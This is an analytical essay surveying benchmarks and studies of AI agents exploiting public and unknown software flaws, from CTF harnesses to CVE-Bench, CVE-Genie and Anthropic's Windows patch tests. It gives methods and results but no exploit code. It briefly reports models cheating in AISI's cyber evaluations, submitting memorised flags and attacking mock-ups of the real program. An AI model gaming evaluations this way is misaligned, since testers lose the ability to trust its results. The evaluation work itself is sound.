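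In December 2024, Turtayev and colleagues at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI abilities, reported solving 81 of 85 InterCode-CTF challenges (95%) with simple changes to the harness. Their agent wrote down its reasoning before each action, made a plan partway through, had more tools and got up to 30 turns. It also had five attempts at each challenge. GPT-4o chose the actions, and a stronger model, o1-preview, wrote the plan.

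The gain did not depend much on o1-preview. When GPT-4o also wrote the plan, the agent still solved 79 challenges. GPT-4o had solved 26 in the basic harness with one attempt and 43 with ten. In the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI reported that GPT-4o solved 19% of the high-school-level challenges in a different set, with ten attempts at each. The difference between the sets may explain part of the gap, but Palisade's comparison suggests that OpenAI could have got much better results from its own model.

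There are three reasons to discount the 95% somewhat. First, Palisade left out 15 challenges, mostly because they needed internet resources that no longer existed. An earlier agent, EnIGMA, had solved 72 of the full 100. If all 72 were among Palisade's 85, EnIGMA's score on that smaller set would be 85%.

Second, GPT models may have seen some of the answers in training. Palisade became suspicious when an agent based on GPT-3.5 got stuck and submitted flags from other challenges. The team then asked an agent to submit flags without solving the challenges, and it got nine right, though seven of those were probably easy enough to solve in a turn or two. Palisade concluded that the training data probably included part of the set, but that the improvement from the better harness was real.

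Third, only three of the 85 challenges are in the two categories named for exploitation, and Palisade's agent solved all three. The rest cover reading compiled code, breaking ciphers, searching disk images and general skills, so the agent's score mainly measures puzzle-solving and provides little evidence about its ability to break into systems.

| Published | Work | Result | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
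| March 2023 | *GPT-4 Technical Report* | Poor at building exploits | Not reached |
| June 2023 | Yang and colleagues | GPT-4 submits a flag in an exploitation puzzle | Established |
| August 2023 | Happe and Cito | GPT-3.5 takes over a test machine | Extended |
| August 2023 | Deng and colleagues | GPT-4 completes 5 of 13 machines, human typing | Not reached |
| Late 2023 | Yang and colleagues | GPT-4 solves 40 of 100 puzzles | Extended by the same team |
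| December 2023 | *Purple Llama CyberSecEval* | No break-ins tested | Not reached |
| February 2024 | Fang and colleagues | GPT-4 exploits 11 of 15 website flaws | Extended |
| March 2024 | Google DeepMind | Gemini solves 24 of 81 puzzles | Confirmed |
| May 2024 | AISI | First published technical results | Confirmed |
| June 2024 | Project Naptime | 100% and 76% on two kinds of memory flaw | Extended |
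| August 2024 | XBOW | 85% of its own web challenges | Extended |
| December 2024 | Turtayev and colleagues | 81 of 85 puzzles | Extended |

### Expert-level challenges

High-school puzzles were now too easy to distinguish the best models, so AISI's expert-level tasks became a better measure. No model could complete any of these tasks before April 2025, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. A year later, Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of attempts. AISI gets the credit for showing this, since it built the tasks and ran the test.

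Some of the rise may come from longer attempts. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens (the pieces of words that models read and write) per attempt in its recent practitioner and expert tests, compared with 2.5 million in its comparison of models on easier tasks since 2022.

But the newest models do well even with the smaller token limit. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for the six tasks in its suite that it expects to take a human expert eight hours or more. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, a newer version of Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt, and did the same on the sixth once AISI removed the limit. The suite is therefore no longer hard enough for AISI to measure the limits of the best models.

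In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. A flag is good evidence of hacking skill only if the agent got it by solving the challenge, so testers now have to read the logs as well as count the flags.

Open models have improved too. None of the eight that Fang and colleagues tested in February 2024 could exploit any of the flaws on the test websites. In July 2026 AISI found that two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as the leading closed models released four to seven months earlier.

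## Exploiting flaws that are already public

After practice challenges, the next milestone is breaking into software that people use. The easiest way is to exploit a one-day vulnerability, a flaw that is already public but still unpatched on the target. Some researchers call it an "N-day" because the patch may have been out for any number of days.

An AI agent reaches this milestone when it uses a public flaw to break into a working copy of the real program without a person typing its commands. The copy can run in a laboratory, as long as nobody has weakened it to help the agent.

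One-day exploitation covers three tasks that differ in what the agent is given. A CVE description is usually a few sentences long. One, for example, describes a WordPress plugin that lacks a permission check on "multiple functions" but doesn't name them. An agent given only this description has to find the functions and work out how to misuse them.

A patch reveals more because it contains the exact lines that the developers changed. Attackers have long compared the old and new versions of a program to find a flaw, a technique called patch diffing. The agent still has to work out what was wrong with the old lines and which input would reach them.

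An agent with a published exploit only has to get it running against its target. That can be fiddly, but it takes much less understanding than inventing the exploit.

Most of the argument about the first demonstration depends on whether the model exploited a flaw that was already public or found a new one. The difference is also important when judging what a model can do. It hardly matters to the owner of an unpatched server, because real attackers use whatever flaws they can find.

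### The April 2024 study

Richard Fang, Rohan Bindu, Akul Gupta and Daniel Kang of the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign have the earliest claim, with a study of public flaws that appeared in April 2024. In that paper, they wrote that, as far as they knew, all earlier work had used toy problems or CTF exercises. All four had also worked on the February study of test websites. Open Philanthropy again paid for part of the research.

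The team collected 15 flaws in open-source software, leaving out any it could not reproduce. Fourteen came from the CVE catalogue. The other was ACIDRain, an attack academics had described in 2017 that targets web shops and similar sites. Thieves had used a form of it to steal $50 million from a cryptocurrency exchange. Most of the flaws were in web software, but the set also included a Python package and a program for running containers, which isolate applications on the same machine. Eight of the 15 were rated high or critical in severity. Eleven became public after GPT-4's training data ended in November 2023, so the model could not have memorised them.

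The agent had only 91 lines of code. It combined a language model, a 1,056-token prompt and ReAct, an existing framework in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. The model could use a web browser, a command line, web search, a file editor and a code interpreter. The prompt encouraged the model to be creative and to try another approach when one failed. The researchers checked by hand whether each attack had worked.

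GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 flaws (87%) at least once in five tries, and 40% of all its tries succeeded. It exploited nine of the 11 newer flaws, so memory doesn't explain the result. One attack took 100 actions, including 70 to find its way around a WordPress site. GPT-4 failed on one program because it couldn't operate the menus, and on another perhaps because the flaw's description was in Chinese.

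The other nine models, GPT-3.5 and eight open-source ones, exploited none of the flaws. ZAP and Metasploit, two tools popular with penetration testers, also failed on all of them, but this comparison is weak because the team could not run the tools on several of the flaws. Metasploit is also largely a library of ready-made exploits, so it may have failed only because nobody had added one for these flaws.

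Without the CVE descriptions, GPT-4 exploited one flaw out of 15 (7%). The researchers concluded that the agent was much better at exploiting flaws than at finding them. However, GPT-4 had correctly identified five of the flaws and could exploit only one of those. If the descriptions had helped only by pointing GPT-4 to the flaw, it should have exploited most of those five. The descriptions must also have helped by supplying details or by giving the agent something to search for on the web.

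### From 40% per try to $8.80 per success

An average run used 347,000 tokens of input, mostly whole web pages and command-line logs, and 1,700 tokens of output. At the prices of the time, the input cost $3.47 and the output $0.05, for a total of $3.52.

Each run cost about $3.52 and 40% of runs succeeded, so an attacker would need 2.5 runs on average for each working attack, at a total cost of $8.80.

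This average includes the money spent on the two flaws that GPT-4 never exploited. Someone targeting one particular flaw might succeed on the first run or never. The 87% success rate is also high in large part because GPT-4 had five tries at each flaw. If each try had an independent 40% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in five would be 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. A laboratory copy can be attacked five times without risk, but on a live system each failed attempt may alert the defenders.

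Fang and colleagues compared the $8.80 with the cost of hiring a security expert at $50 an hour. They estimated that the expert would need half an hour per flaw, which comes to $25, or 2.8 times as much. The $8.80 does not include the researchers' time for setting up the targets and checking the results.

### The objections

On 21 April 2024 the security researcher Chris Rohlf published a reply, *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*. He reported finding public exploits for 11 of the flaws. Most were a few lines long, and the US government's vulnerability database linked to all of them. The agent could search the web, so it could have looked them up. Rohlf also gave GPT-4, without web search, the description of one flaw. GPT-4 failed because the description left out a detail that the public exploits contained.

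Fang and colleagues had suggested that GPT-4's success might be an "emergent capability", an ability that appears suddenly in larger models. Rohlf thought it looked more like useful automation, with the model finding existing code and piecing it together.

Rohlf also objected that the flaws were few and mostly simple. Thousands of CVEs appear every year, and choosing those that are easy to reproduce favours flaws with good public documentation. The team had not released its prompt, its code or the model's output, so nobody could check what the agent had done. Rohlf could not tell whether the agent could read the source code of the programs it attacked.

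Another critic, Shanchieh Yang of the Rochester Institute of Technology, questioned whether the agent had worked without any human help. In an interview with Gregory (2024) on IBM's security blog, Yang described language models as a "co-pilot" for hacking that still needs human instructions and feedback.

The Illinois researchers' claim was more modest than some of the headlines. Kang told Dark Reading, for its article *GPT-4 Can Exploit Most Vulns Just by Reading Threat Advisories*, that the agent did nothing an expert human couldn't. The team had shown OpenAI its results before publishing. OpenAI asked the team not to release the prompt, but the team offered to share it on request. The nine other models in the study worked in the same framework and none exploited a single flaw, which is some evidence that copying was not trivial.

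### How much of the claim survives

The most serious objection to the result is that the agent may have adapted a published exploit, instead of working from a description, for as many as 11 of the 15 flaws. Rohlf didn't show that it did, and the logs needed to check aren't public. Running the agent again with the description but without web search would have shown whether it could exploit the flaws from the description alone.

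Very little evidence remains that GPT-4 could write exploits from descriptions alone. Rohlf found no public exploit for four of the 15 flaws, and GPT-4 failed on only two overall, so it must have exploited at least two of those four. But one of those two may be ACIDRain, which already had an academic paper about it.

The claim to have shown one-day exploitation is stronger, because real attackers can search the web too. An agent that finds a public exploit, adapts it and breaks in has still exploited a one-day flaw. The flaws were simple, which limits how far the result extends but doesn't change its date. Simple flaws can still be serious, and two of the 15 were critical.

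The team withheld the prompt and logs, which weakens the evidence for the AI's role. The agent's design had no step for a human, which answers Yang's question, but readers have to take the team's word that nobody stepped in. The offer to share the prompt helps a little. The first known case of a language-model agent exploiting public flaws in real software was therefore published in April 2024, if the claim allows for exploits that were already published.

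Software could automatically produce exploits for patched flaws before language models could. In 2008, David Brumley and colleagues published *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible*. Their software compared programs before and after a patch and automatically produced exploits for five Microsoft programs.

### CVE-Bench

The same laboratory ran the first large follow-up. *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) is a set of 40 critical flaws in open-source web applications, all from CVEs that appeared in May and June 2024. Fang, Gupta and Kang co-wrote the paper, so it wasn't independent confirmation. The US AI Safety Institute, a government body similar to AISI, contributed to the benchmark, and Open Philanthropy again helped fund it.

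CVE-Bench fixed several weaknesses of the 2024 study. The benchmark's code and data are public. The researchers wrote or reproduced a working exploit for every flaw to make sure that every task was solvable. An automatic grader checks whether the agent has reached any of eight goals, such as logging in as the administrator or reading a secret database table.

The agent gets the CVE description in the "one-day" setting but not in the "zero-day" setting. The name "zero-day" is misleading, because the flaws are the same public ones in both. The Illinois group had used "zero-day" the same way in a June 2024 paper on teams of agents.

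Zhu and colleagues tested three agents, all using GPT-4o, with five attempts at each flaw and up to 30 rounds of action per attempt. The best success rate for agents given a description of the flaw is 13% in the paper's introduction but 25% in its results. Both are far below the 87% that GPT-4 achieved in the 2024 study. The flaws were harder on average than those in the earlier study, and the 30-round limit may have cut off some attacks, since five of the 15 flaws in the 2024 study took GPT-4 more than 30 actions on average. With a description, each attempt cost between $0.70 and $1.70, depending on the agent.

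The logs provide evidence the earlier study lacked. In one case, the agent connected to the wrong port, corrected its mistake, and built a working attack directly from the CVE description. In another, the described flaw was on one page of a payroll program, but the agent broke in through a different, easier flaw in the login form. The grader counted this as a success, so some of the "one-day" successes don't involve the public flaw.

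The grader also made mistakes. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) presented a checklist for tests of this kind and applied it to CVE-Bench. The resulting changes reduced the overestimation of agents' performance by 33%.

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), an unrelated group at Fudan University in Shanghai, later used a corrected version in *CyberEvolver*. They built a system that studies its failed attempts and rewrites its own harness before trying again, with up to 16 runs per flaw. With the Chinese model Kimi-K2.5, it exploited 45% of the flaws when given their descriptions. Without any rewriting, the starting agent exploited 26% in one run and 37.5% in 16 runs. With three other open models, the system exploited between 32.5% and 40%. In 2024, all eight open-source models had scored zero on the Illinois group's first set.

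### CVE-Genie

In September 2025, academics at Boston University, UC Santa Barbara, Arizona State and UNSW Sydney published the earliest independent confirmation among these works, on a much larger scale. *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) describes CVE-Genie, a system that takes a CVE number and tries to produce everything needed to demonstrate the flaw. The team wanted to build collections of real flaws for testing security tools.

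CVE-Genie first downloads the vulnerable version of the program and collects the flaw's description, the patch and any public exploit. Other agents then install the program, write an exploit, and write a script that checks whether the exploit worked. Further agents review the logs of each stage.

The system includes critics because the models sometimes built a mock-up of a program that was hard to install and attacked that instead. The models also tended to install the latest version, in which the developers had already fixed the flaw. Working alone, OpenAI's o3 could not complete the whole process for even one CVE, though it was the best of the tested models at writing exploits within the larger system.

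Researchers ran CVE-Genie on 841 CVEs published between June 2024 and May 2025, all after o3's training data ended. It reproduced 428 of them (51%) in 267 projects. The average cost was $2.77 per CVE. If that average includes the failures, each success cost about $5.44. The researchers released their code, the exploits and full logs.

The 51% is less impressive than it sounds. It mixes all three tasks, because CVE-Genie copies a public exploit when it finds one. Reproducing a flaw also only means triggering it. In the paper's main example, the exploit crashes a program that reads database commands, which is harmful but is not a break-in. Even so, a separate group had confirmed with public evidence that agents could turn public information into working attacks on a wide range of real software.

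### Security practitioners

In April 2025 the security researcher Matt Keeley used AI to write an exploit for CVE-2025-32433, a flaw in the Erlang/OTP software for logging in to machines remotely. Keeley said that no public exploit existed at the time, which would rule out simple copying. On 18 April a writer on the oss-sec mailing list called the work "very impressive" but pointed out that the developers' fix included a regression test, a small program that checks whether an old mistake has returned. The writer called this test "almost a public PoC" (a proof of concept that triggers the flaw).

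Keeley's exploit was therefore built from a patch, and the patch was unusually helpful. Keeley said AI did most of the work, so it is also unclear how much a person steered the model. A single success doesn't give a failure rate, so the result can't be compared with the academics' percentages. The exploit was valuable because it showed that a practitioner with ordinary commercial tools could produce one this way within days of a flaw's disclosure.

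By 2026 practitioners had automated the whole process. The tl;dr sec newsletter issue *AI Auto Exploiting Vulnerabilities, GitHub RCE, Autonomous Cloud Hacking Agent* describes MOAK, a system by Niv Hoffman, Yair Saban and others. It reads a CVE description and the related code changes, rebuilds the vulnerable system, writes an exploit and checks whether the result is realistic. Using the public models Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, MOAK produced exploits for 174 of 178 flaws, all newer than the models' training data.

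All 178 came from a list of flaws that attackers had already exploited, so the builders knew that each could be exploited. Such flaws also tend to attract detailed write-ups. The 98% is therefore not an estimate for public flaws in general, though defenders have most reason to worry about the flaws that attackers have already exploited.

### Working from the patch, without the internet

Anthropic ran the test that best answers Rohlf's main objection. In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, published on 8 June 2026, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues gave Claude models recent patches but no internet access, so the models couldn't look up public exploits.

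The first set contained 18 patches to the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript, the programming language of web pages. The researchers removed the regression tests, whose presence had been the objection to Keeley's case. Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's most capable model, triggered 14 of the flaws and turned eight of them into working exploits. Opus 4.8 produced two exploits, and two older models produced one each. The grader accepted an exploit only if it read a secret file on the vulnerable version and failed on the patched one. However, the target was the JavaScript component alone, so an attacker would have had to do more work to take over a computer through the full browser.

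The second set was harder, because Microsoft doesn't publish the source code of Windows. The models got the compiled program before and after each of 21 patches, an automatic comparison of the two, and Microsoft's short public notice. All the flaws were newer than the models' training data. Mythos Preview triggered 18 of them. It was the only model to complete exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, and it did so for eight of the flaws.

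Anthropic was testing its own models, and a result like this helps it argue that they are powerful and need careful handling. But the Windows test rules out memorisation and web search, the two simplest explanations for GPT-4's success in 2024.

Academics at the University of California, Riverside, studied patches too, but divided the work between a model and a fuzzer. The model reads a patch to the Linux kernel and works out which operations lead to the flaw, and the fuzzer searches for the exact values that trigger it. Li, Pu and colleagues (2026) report in *SyzHarness* that the system triggered 78 of 100 flaws, in 2.9 hours on average. In one example, a model working alone found the right route and setting but chose a value that did nothing. The system stops once it has triggered the flaw, so it doesn't write full exploits.

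Government institutes have contributed less to tests of public flaws than to tests on practice challenges and cyber ranges. Their clearest contribution is the US institute's help with CVE-Bench. In 2026, the research group Epoch AI concluded from several benchmarks, including AISI's cyber ranges, that the leading models could find flaws in real code and write exploits for them.

| Published | Work | Kind of group | Agent's starting material | Result | Status |
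|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Fang and colleagues | Academics | Description and web search | 13 of 15 exploited | Established |
| March 2025 | Zhu and colleagues | Academics, with a government institute | Description | 13% or 25% of 40 exploited | Extended by the same laboratory |
| April 2025 | Keeley | Practitioner | Patch with a regression test | One exploit | Human role unclear |
| September 2025 | Ullah and colleagues | Academics | Description, patch and any public exploit | 428 of 841 reproduced | Confirmed |
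| 2026 | Hoffman, Saban and others | Practitioners | Description and code changes | 174 of 178 exploited | Extended |
| May 2026 | Fan and colleagues | Academics | Description | 45% of 40 exploited | Confirmed |
| June 2026 | Xiao and colleagues | AI developer | Patch, no internet | 8 of 18 (Firefox) and 8 of 21 (Windows) exploited | Extended |
| September 2026 | Li and colleagues | Academics | Patch, with a fuzzer | 78 of 100 triggered | Not reached |

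### The price and speed of an exploit

The eight Windows exploits cost $15,700 in model fees, or about $2,000 each. That is more than 200 times the $8.80 per exploit in the 2024 study, but the targets were very different. An attack on the Windows kernel has to get past several layers of protection, whereas many of the flaws in the 2024 study took only a few lines of code to exploit.

Human labour is the better comparison, but the half-hour per flaw that Fang and colleagues assumed now looks too short. Zhu and colleagues needed between 5 and 24 hours to install each program and reproduce its exploit. Ullah and colleagues cite an earlier project that spent more than 3,600 hours on 368 Linux flaws, or about ten hours each. At $50 an hour, that is about $500 per flaw, whereas CVE-Genie did the same kind of work, including installation, for a few dollars per flaw.

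Speed may matter more than price, because attackers can use a one-day flaw only until the owner installs the patch. In a 2020 analysis cited by Xiao and colleagues, the security company Mandiant found that attackers had taken a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 public flaws. Mythos Preview finished its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour. For the Firefox patches in the test, the median time between the public fix and the release that delivered it to users was 19 days.

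With each patch, Microsoft publishes a forecast of how likely attackers are to exploit the flaw, which helps companies decide which patches to install first. It had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as "less likely" or "unlikely". Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14 and gained full control of the machine through one that Microsoft had rated "unlikely".

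## Unknown flaws found with language models before November 2024

In every test of public flaws, somebody had already shown that the program was vulnerable. The next milestone is finding a flaw in real software that its makers don't know about. A finding counts here if a language model did part of the work and someone confirmed that the flaw is real, even if nobody wrote an exploit.

Most of the disagreement is about how much the model must contribute for a find to count, especially when a fuzzer does the searching. By early 2024, academics had used language models with fuzzers to find unknown flaws, months before companies began announcing finds that autumn.

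### Models that write for fuzzers

Programs reject most random input immediately, so a fuzzer that sends only random bytes rarely gets past the first checks. To reach the code behind them, a fuzzer needs inputs that are almost valid. Engineers can collect examples of such inputs or write rules for building them, but this takes time and expert knowledge. Language models have many valid inputs in their training data and can do some of this work.

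In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Fuzzers*, Deng, Xia and colleagues (2022) had models write whole test programs. Their system, TitanFuzz, tests PyTorch and TensorFlow, two collections of functions that developers use to build AI systems. OpenAI's Codex model first writes short Python programs that call a chosen function. TitanFuzz then blanks out parts of these programs, and a second model, InCoder, fills the gaps with new code. The system favours programs that pass the result of one function to another, because some bugs appear only in such combinations. It runs each program on an ordinary processor and on a graphics chip, and flags a possible bug if the results differ.

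TitanFuzz detected 65 bugs, including 41 confirmed to be new, but the paper doesn't show that they were vulnerabilities. In one of them, PyTorch mishandled negative zero on the CPU, so dividing 1 by the result gave minus infinity there and plus infinity on the GPU. It is hard to see how an attacker could use this bug.

*Large Language Model guided Protocol Fuzzing* (Meng, Mirchev and colleagues, 2024) describes *ChatAFL*, a system that found flaws more clearly relevant to security. ChatAFL tests servers that communicate through a protocol, a set of rules for the form and order of messages. The rules for one video-streaming protocol fill a 92-page document written for human readers. ChatGPT's training data included such documents, so ChatAFL prompts the model to give the rules in a form that a fuzzer can use.

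The researchers checked this by asking the model for the streaming protocol's rules 50 times. For nine of the ten message types, its answers always matched the rules that two of the researchers had extracted by hand in eight hours. For the tenth, 15 of the 50 answers left out an optional line. ChatAFL also uses the model to add missing message types to the recorded conversations that the fuzzer starts from, and to suggest a next message when the fuzzer stops reaching new code. The fuzzer itself alters the messages, sends them and checks for failures.

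ChatAFL found nine previously unknown flaws, seven of them in Live555, a video-streaming server. Meng and colleagues judged from the type of mistake that seven of the nine might let an attacker run code on the server, but they reported no working exploits. The developers had confirmed seven flaws and fixed three by the time the team submitted its paper.

The team also ran two ordinary fuzzers on the same versions, also for ten runs of 24 hours each. One found three of the nine flaws and the other found four, and together they missed five. To trigger one of those five, a user has to set up a video, play it, pause it and play it again. The recorded conversations contained no "pause" message and neither ordinary fuzzer ever produced one, but the model added it. This comparison is much better evidence of what the model contributed than a list of flaws.

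Meng and colleagues tested a version of Live555 dated 10 May 2023 and presented their paper at a conference that began on 26 February 2024. They must have found the Live555 flaws between those dates.

### KernelGPT

At about the same time, a group at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign used GPT-4 to help fuzz the Linux kernel. The first version of the paper dates from the end of 2023, and *KernelGPT* (Yang, Zhao and Zhang, 2025) gives the final results.

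Programs request services from the kernel, such as opening a file, through "system calls". Syzkaller, a leading kernel fuzzer, tries sequences of these calls, but it works well only on calls that someone has described. A description specifies which device to open, which command numbers the device accepts and what data must accompany each command. Experts write most descriptions by hand, and many drivers, the parts of the kernel that operate hardware, have none.

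KernelGPT gives GPT-4 a driver's source code and prompts it to write the description. GPT-4 names any other function whose code it needs, and KernelGPT supplies that code. A tool then checks the description for errors, and GPT-4 corrects them. One driver kept its device name in an unusual place, and an older, rule-based tool picked up the wrong name. GPT-4 found the right one, and its description led to the discovery of three new bugs in that driver.

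GPT-4 described 532 system calls in under five hours for $34. Syzkaller used these descriptions to find 24 unknown bugs. Kernel developers confirmed 21 of them and had fixed 12 by the final version of the paper. Eleven received CVEs. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, confirmed one of the bugs. One bug makes the kernel use memory that it has already released, which attackers can often exploit, but others only leak memory or make a task hang.

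The team says Syzkaller could not have found any of the 24 flaws with its existing descriptions. In 24-hour runs, however, the new descriptions only raised the average number of different kernel crashes from 16 to 17.7. They helped by letting Syzkaller test neglected parts of the kernel. The team also had models write the fuzzer's inputs directly, as in TitanFuzz, but this did notably worse than plain Syzkaller.

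The models in TitanFuzz, ChatAFL and KernelGPT did not have to look for vulnerabilities or recognise them, which is a reason to give the fuzzers much of the credit. But the flaws were new, and finding many of them required the models' help.

These academics disagree about who first used a language model for fuzzing. Meng and colleagues credit CODAMOSA, a system that generates tests for Python code. Deng and colleagues describe another forerunner, COMFORT, which used OpenAI's GPT-2 model to write test programs for JavaScript engines. They say their own work differs because COMFORT needed extra training for its task and relied on additional rules to produce the inputs.

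### The "zero-day" flaws in the teams paper

The title of a June 2024 paper by Fang, Bindu and colleagues, *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, suggests that AI agents had found unknown flaws and used them to break in. The paper followed up their April study of publicly known flaws, in which GPT-4 had nearly always failed without a description of the flaw.

The flaws in the new study were public too. The paper lists their CVE numbers with publication dates from 1 February to 15 May 2024. (The text mentions 15 flaws, but the list has 14.) The researchers withheld the descriptions from the agents and made sure that the agents didn't look the flaws up online. The agents' model, GPT-4 Turbo, had training data only up to December 2023, before any of the listed flaws were published.

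Fang and colleagues define a zero-day as a flaw unknown to the "deployer", the person or organisation running the software. Under this definition, a flaw that has been public for a year is still a zero-day if the deployer hasn't heard of it. *AutoPentest* (2025), a paper on a later hacking agent, refers to the study's "so-called" zero-day vulnerabilities.

The experiment tested whether a team of agents can find and exploit a flaw without being given a description of it. A single agent tends to get stuck on its first idea, so the researchers divided the work. A planning agent explores the website and decides what to try on which page. A manager then chooses among six specialists, including one for SQL injection, and passes on information from earlier attempts. The team exploited 53% of the flaws within five attempts, 2.7 times as many as a single GPT-4 agent that also had no descriptions.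 Replacing the specialists with one general agent cut the success rate per attempt to a quarter of what it had been.

The June version gives that success rate as 33.3%. A later revision gives 18%, at a cost of $24.40 per success.

Testing a model on known flaws without describing them lets researchers count the ones it misses, as planting flaws does, but it also guarantees that each website has a flaw. The researchers also chose flaws with a clear trigger that they could reproduce. Someone looking for unknown flaws can't assume that a website has a flaw or that the flaw will be easy to trigger. The paper extended the group's April result. Its title inaccurately calls the flaws "zero-day", since they were already known and only their descriptions were withheld.

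One run may have come closer to what the paper's title claims. The researchers had given the agent a login for a website-building program, and it published a post with a script hidden in it. The attack worked through a different flaw from the one in the CVE. If nobody had reported that flaw, it was a real zero-day. But it may not have been a flaw at all, because some programs deliberately let administrators post scripts.

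### Ortega's OpenBSD flaw

The security researcher Alfredo Ortega made the earliest claim here that a model found an unknown flaw without a fuzzer. On 17 August 2024, in a reply to Wheeler's summary of the AIxCC semifinal on the oss-security mailing list, Ortega (2024) wrote that he had found "a real bug" in the free operating system OpenBSD using Mistral-Medium, a model from the French company Mistral.

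The bug was a heap overflow, a type of buffer overflow, in the code that handles the kernel's records of multicast traffic (messages that go to many computers at once). Such an overflow can be much more serious than a simple crash, because an attacker who controls the overflowing data may be able to take over the machine.

Ortega has given two dates for the discovery. In the August post he said he found the flaw "almost 6 months ago", which points to late February or March 2024. According to Kowatek's *Google Researchers Claim First Vulnerability Found Using AI*, Ortega later wrote on X that he had found it in April and published it in June. Both dates are his own recollection, and they can't both be exact, so the discovery dates from between late February and April 2024. Publication in June is plausible, but the firm date is 17 August, when his post linked to a write-up and to the tool he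 had used.

It is also unclear how much of the work Ortega did himself. He called the tool simple and released it as open source, so others could try it. But he probably knew where to look. Core Security's 2007 notice *OpenBSD's IPv6 mbufs Remote Kernel Buffer Overflow* credits an Alfredo Ortega with finding another overflow in OpenBSD's networking code. If this is the same person, he was unusually well qualified to choose the code for the model to read and to tell real warnings from false ones.

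The August post doesn't mention a fix or a response from OpenBSD's developers. Wheeler replied two days later that the bug was "even more evidence that LLMs can find at least some vulnerabilities". He was relying on Ortega's account, which is weaker evidence than confirmation from the developers.

### Team Atlanta's SQLite flaw

Team Atlanta's discovery is much better documented. In the AIxCC semifinal in August 2024, the team's system, Atlantis, found a flaw in SQLite that nobody had planted. Team Atlanta's *Autonomously Uncovering and Fixing a Hidden Vulnerability in SQLite3* reports that the team didn't know beforehand that SQLite would be a target, and that no other team found a real bug.

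The flaw was in SQLite's text search feature. A user setting up a search index can choose options, such as whether capital letters matter, by giving each option's name followed by its value. If the user left out the value, SQLite read the next place in memory anyway. That place contained a zero, because SQLite fills new memory with zeros. SQLite then treated the zero as the address of the missing value and crashed, an error called a null-pointer dereference. A single database command could cause it.

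The flaw was minor. An attacker would have to be able to send such a command to the database, and would normally only cause a crash. Team Atlanta itself wrote that human researchers might consider the bug trivial. Mark Brand of Google's Big Sleep team said in IT Brew's *Google's Big Sleep AI agent finds a zero day* (2024) that attackers can't usually take control of a system through this kind of bug, so his team wanted to see whether its own tool could find something worse.

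SQLite's maintainer fixed the flaw on 6 August 2024, the week of the semifinal. Atlantis must have found it by then, and this date doesn't depend on the team's own records. The discovery earned no points because the contest counted only planted flaws, but the organisers acknowledged it at the closing ceremony.

Atlantis searched automatically, but people may have had to recognise that the flaw it found was new. According to Georgia Tech's *Cybersecurity Team Wins $2 Million in Grand Challenge Semi-Final*, the team noticed discrepancies on the scoreboard, then discovered and reported the bug. This account may be garbled, because the university describes the bug as being "in the competition itself", which doesn't fit a mistake in SQLite's code.

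It is also uncertain how much the language models contributed. Atlantis combines them with conventional program analysis, which examines code and runs it. The models follow instructions based on how the team's own experts review code. Team Atlanta described the design only in outline, so it is unclear whether a model spotted the missing check or an automatic test triggered the crash first.

Atlantis also wrote a patch in about 15 minutes. It made SQLite check that a value existed before reading it. The maintainer's patch rejected any list with an unpaired option and also changed two similar functions. Those two changes were unnecessary because both functions already had the check.

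### ZeroPath and Vulnhuntr

In late October 2024, two security companies announced that their tools had found many unknown flaws by reading code. ZeroPath, which sells one of these tools, published its list on 29 October in *Autonomous Discovery of Critical Zero-Days* (Karger, 2024). The list has 19 flaws, with dates from 21 July to 24 October. Four of them are in open-source projects owned by Netflix, Hulu and Salesforce.

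ZeroPath's tool first maps which functions in a program call which others. It marks the functions that outsiders can reach and the login checks that protect them. It then uses fixed rules to search for common kinds of mistakes, while AI agents propose attacks and check whether the code would allow them. A model then estimates how likely each attack is to work, and the tool discards the unlikely ones.

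Ten of the 19 flaws were failures to check what a user is allowed to do. Most of these were in RAGFlow, a program for answering questions about documents. For example, one user could read or delete another user's conversations. This doesn't cause a crash, so an ordinary fuzzer would not detect it. ZeroPath's list is therefore a useful addition to the fuzzing results, though Karger admits that most of the flaws were simple enough for a human reviewer to find, and some for an ordinary scanner.

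Karger gives little evidence for the word "autonomous" in his title. He doesn't report how many false alarms the tool produced or how much sorting the staff did. He lists one date for each flaw, which could be the date of discovery or of the report. Only three of the 19 flaws had CVE numbers. Karger's history of the field is also unreliable, because he credits AIxCC researchers with the first practical demonstrations in early 2023, months before the contest was announced in August of that year.

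Protect AI, which specialises in securing AI software, had released its own tool, Vulnhuntr, about a week earlier. It looks for remotely exploitable flaws in Python programs. Dark Reading's *Open Source LLM Tool Sniffs Out Python Zero-Days* (2024) describes how it works. The tool gives Anthropic's Claude model a small piece of the program and a detailed prompt about one type of flaw. Claude then selects more pieces to read until it has traced the data from the user's input to the server's output. Its final output includes an explanation of the flaw, a sample exploit and a confidence rating.

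Protect AI reported more than a dozen previously unknown flaws. One, in RAGFlow, let attackers run their own code on the server, and the developers had already fixed it. Protect AI's tool, Vulnhuntr, was free and open source from the start, so outsiders could run it on the same programs, which they could not do with ZeroPath's product. A rerun might give different answers, however, because *Researchers Debut AI Tool That Helps Detect Zero-Days* (Asokan, 2024) reported on 21 October that the tool's results were still somewhat inconsistent.

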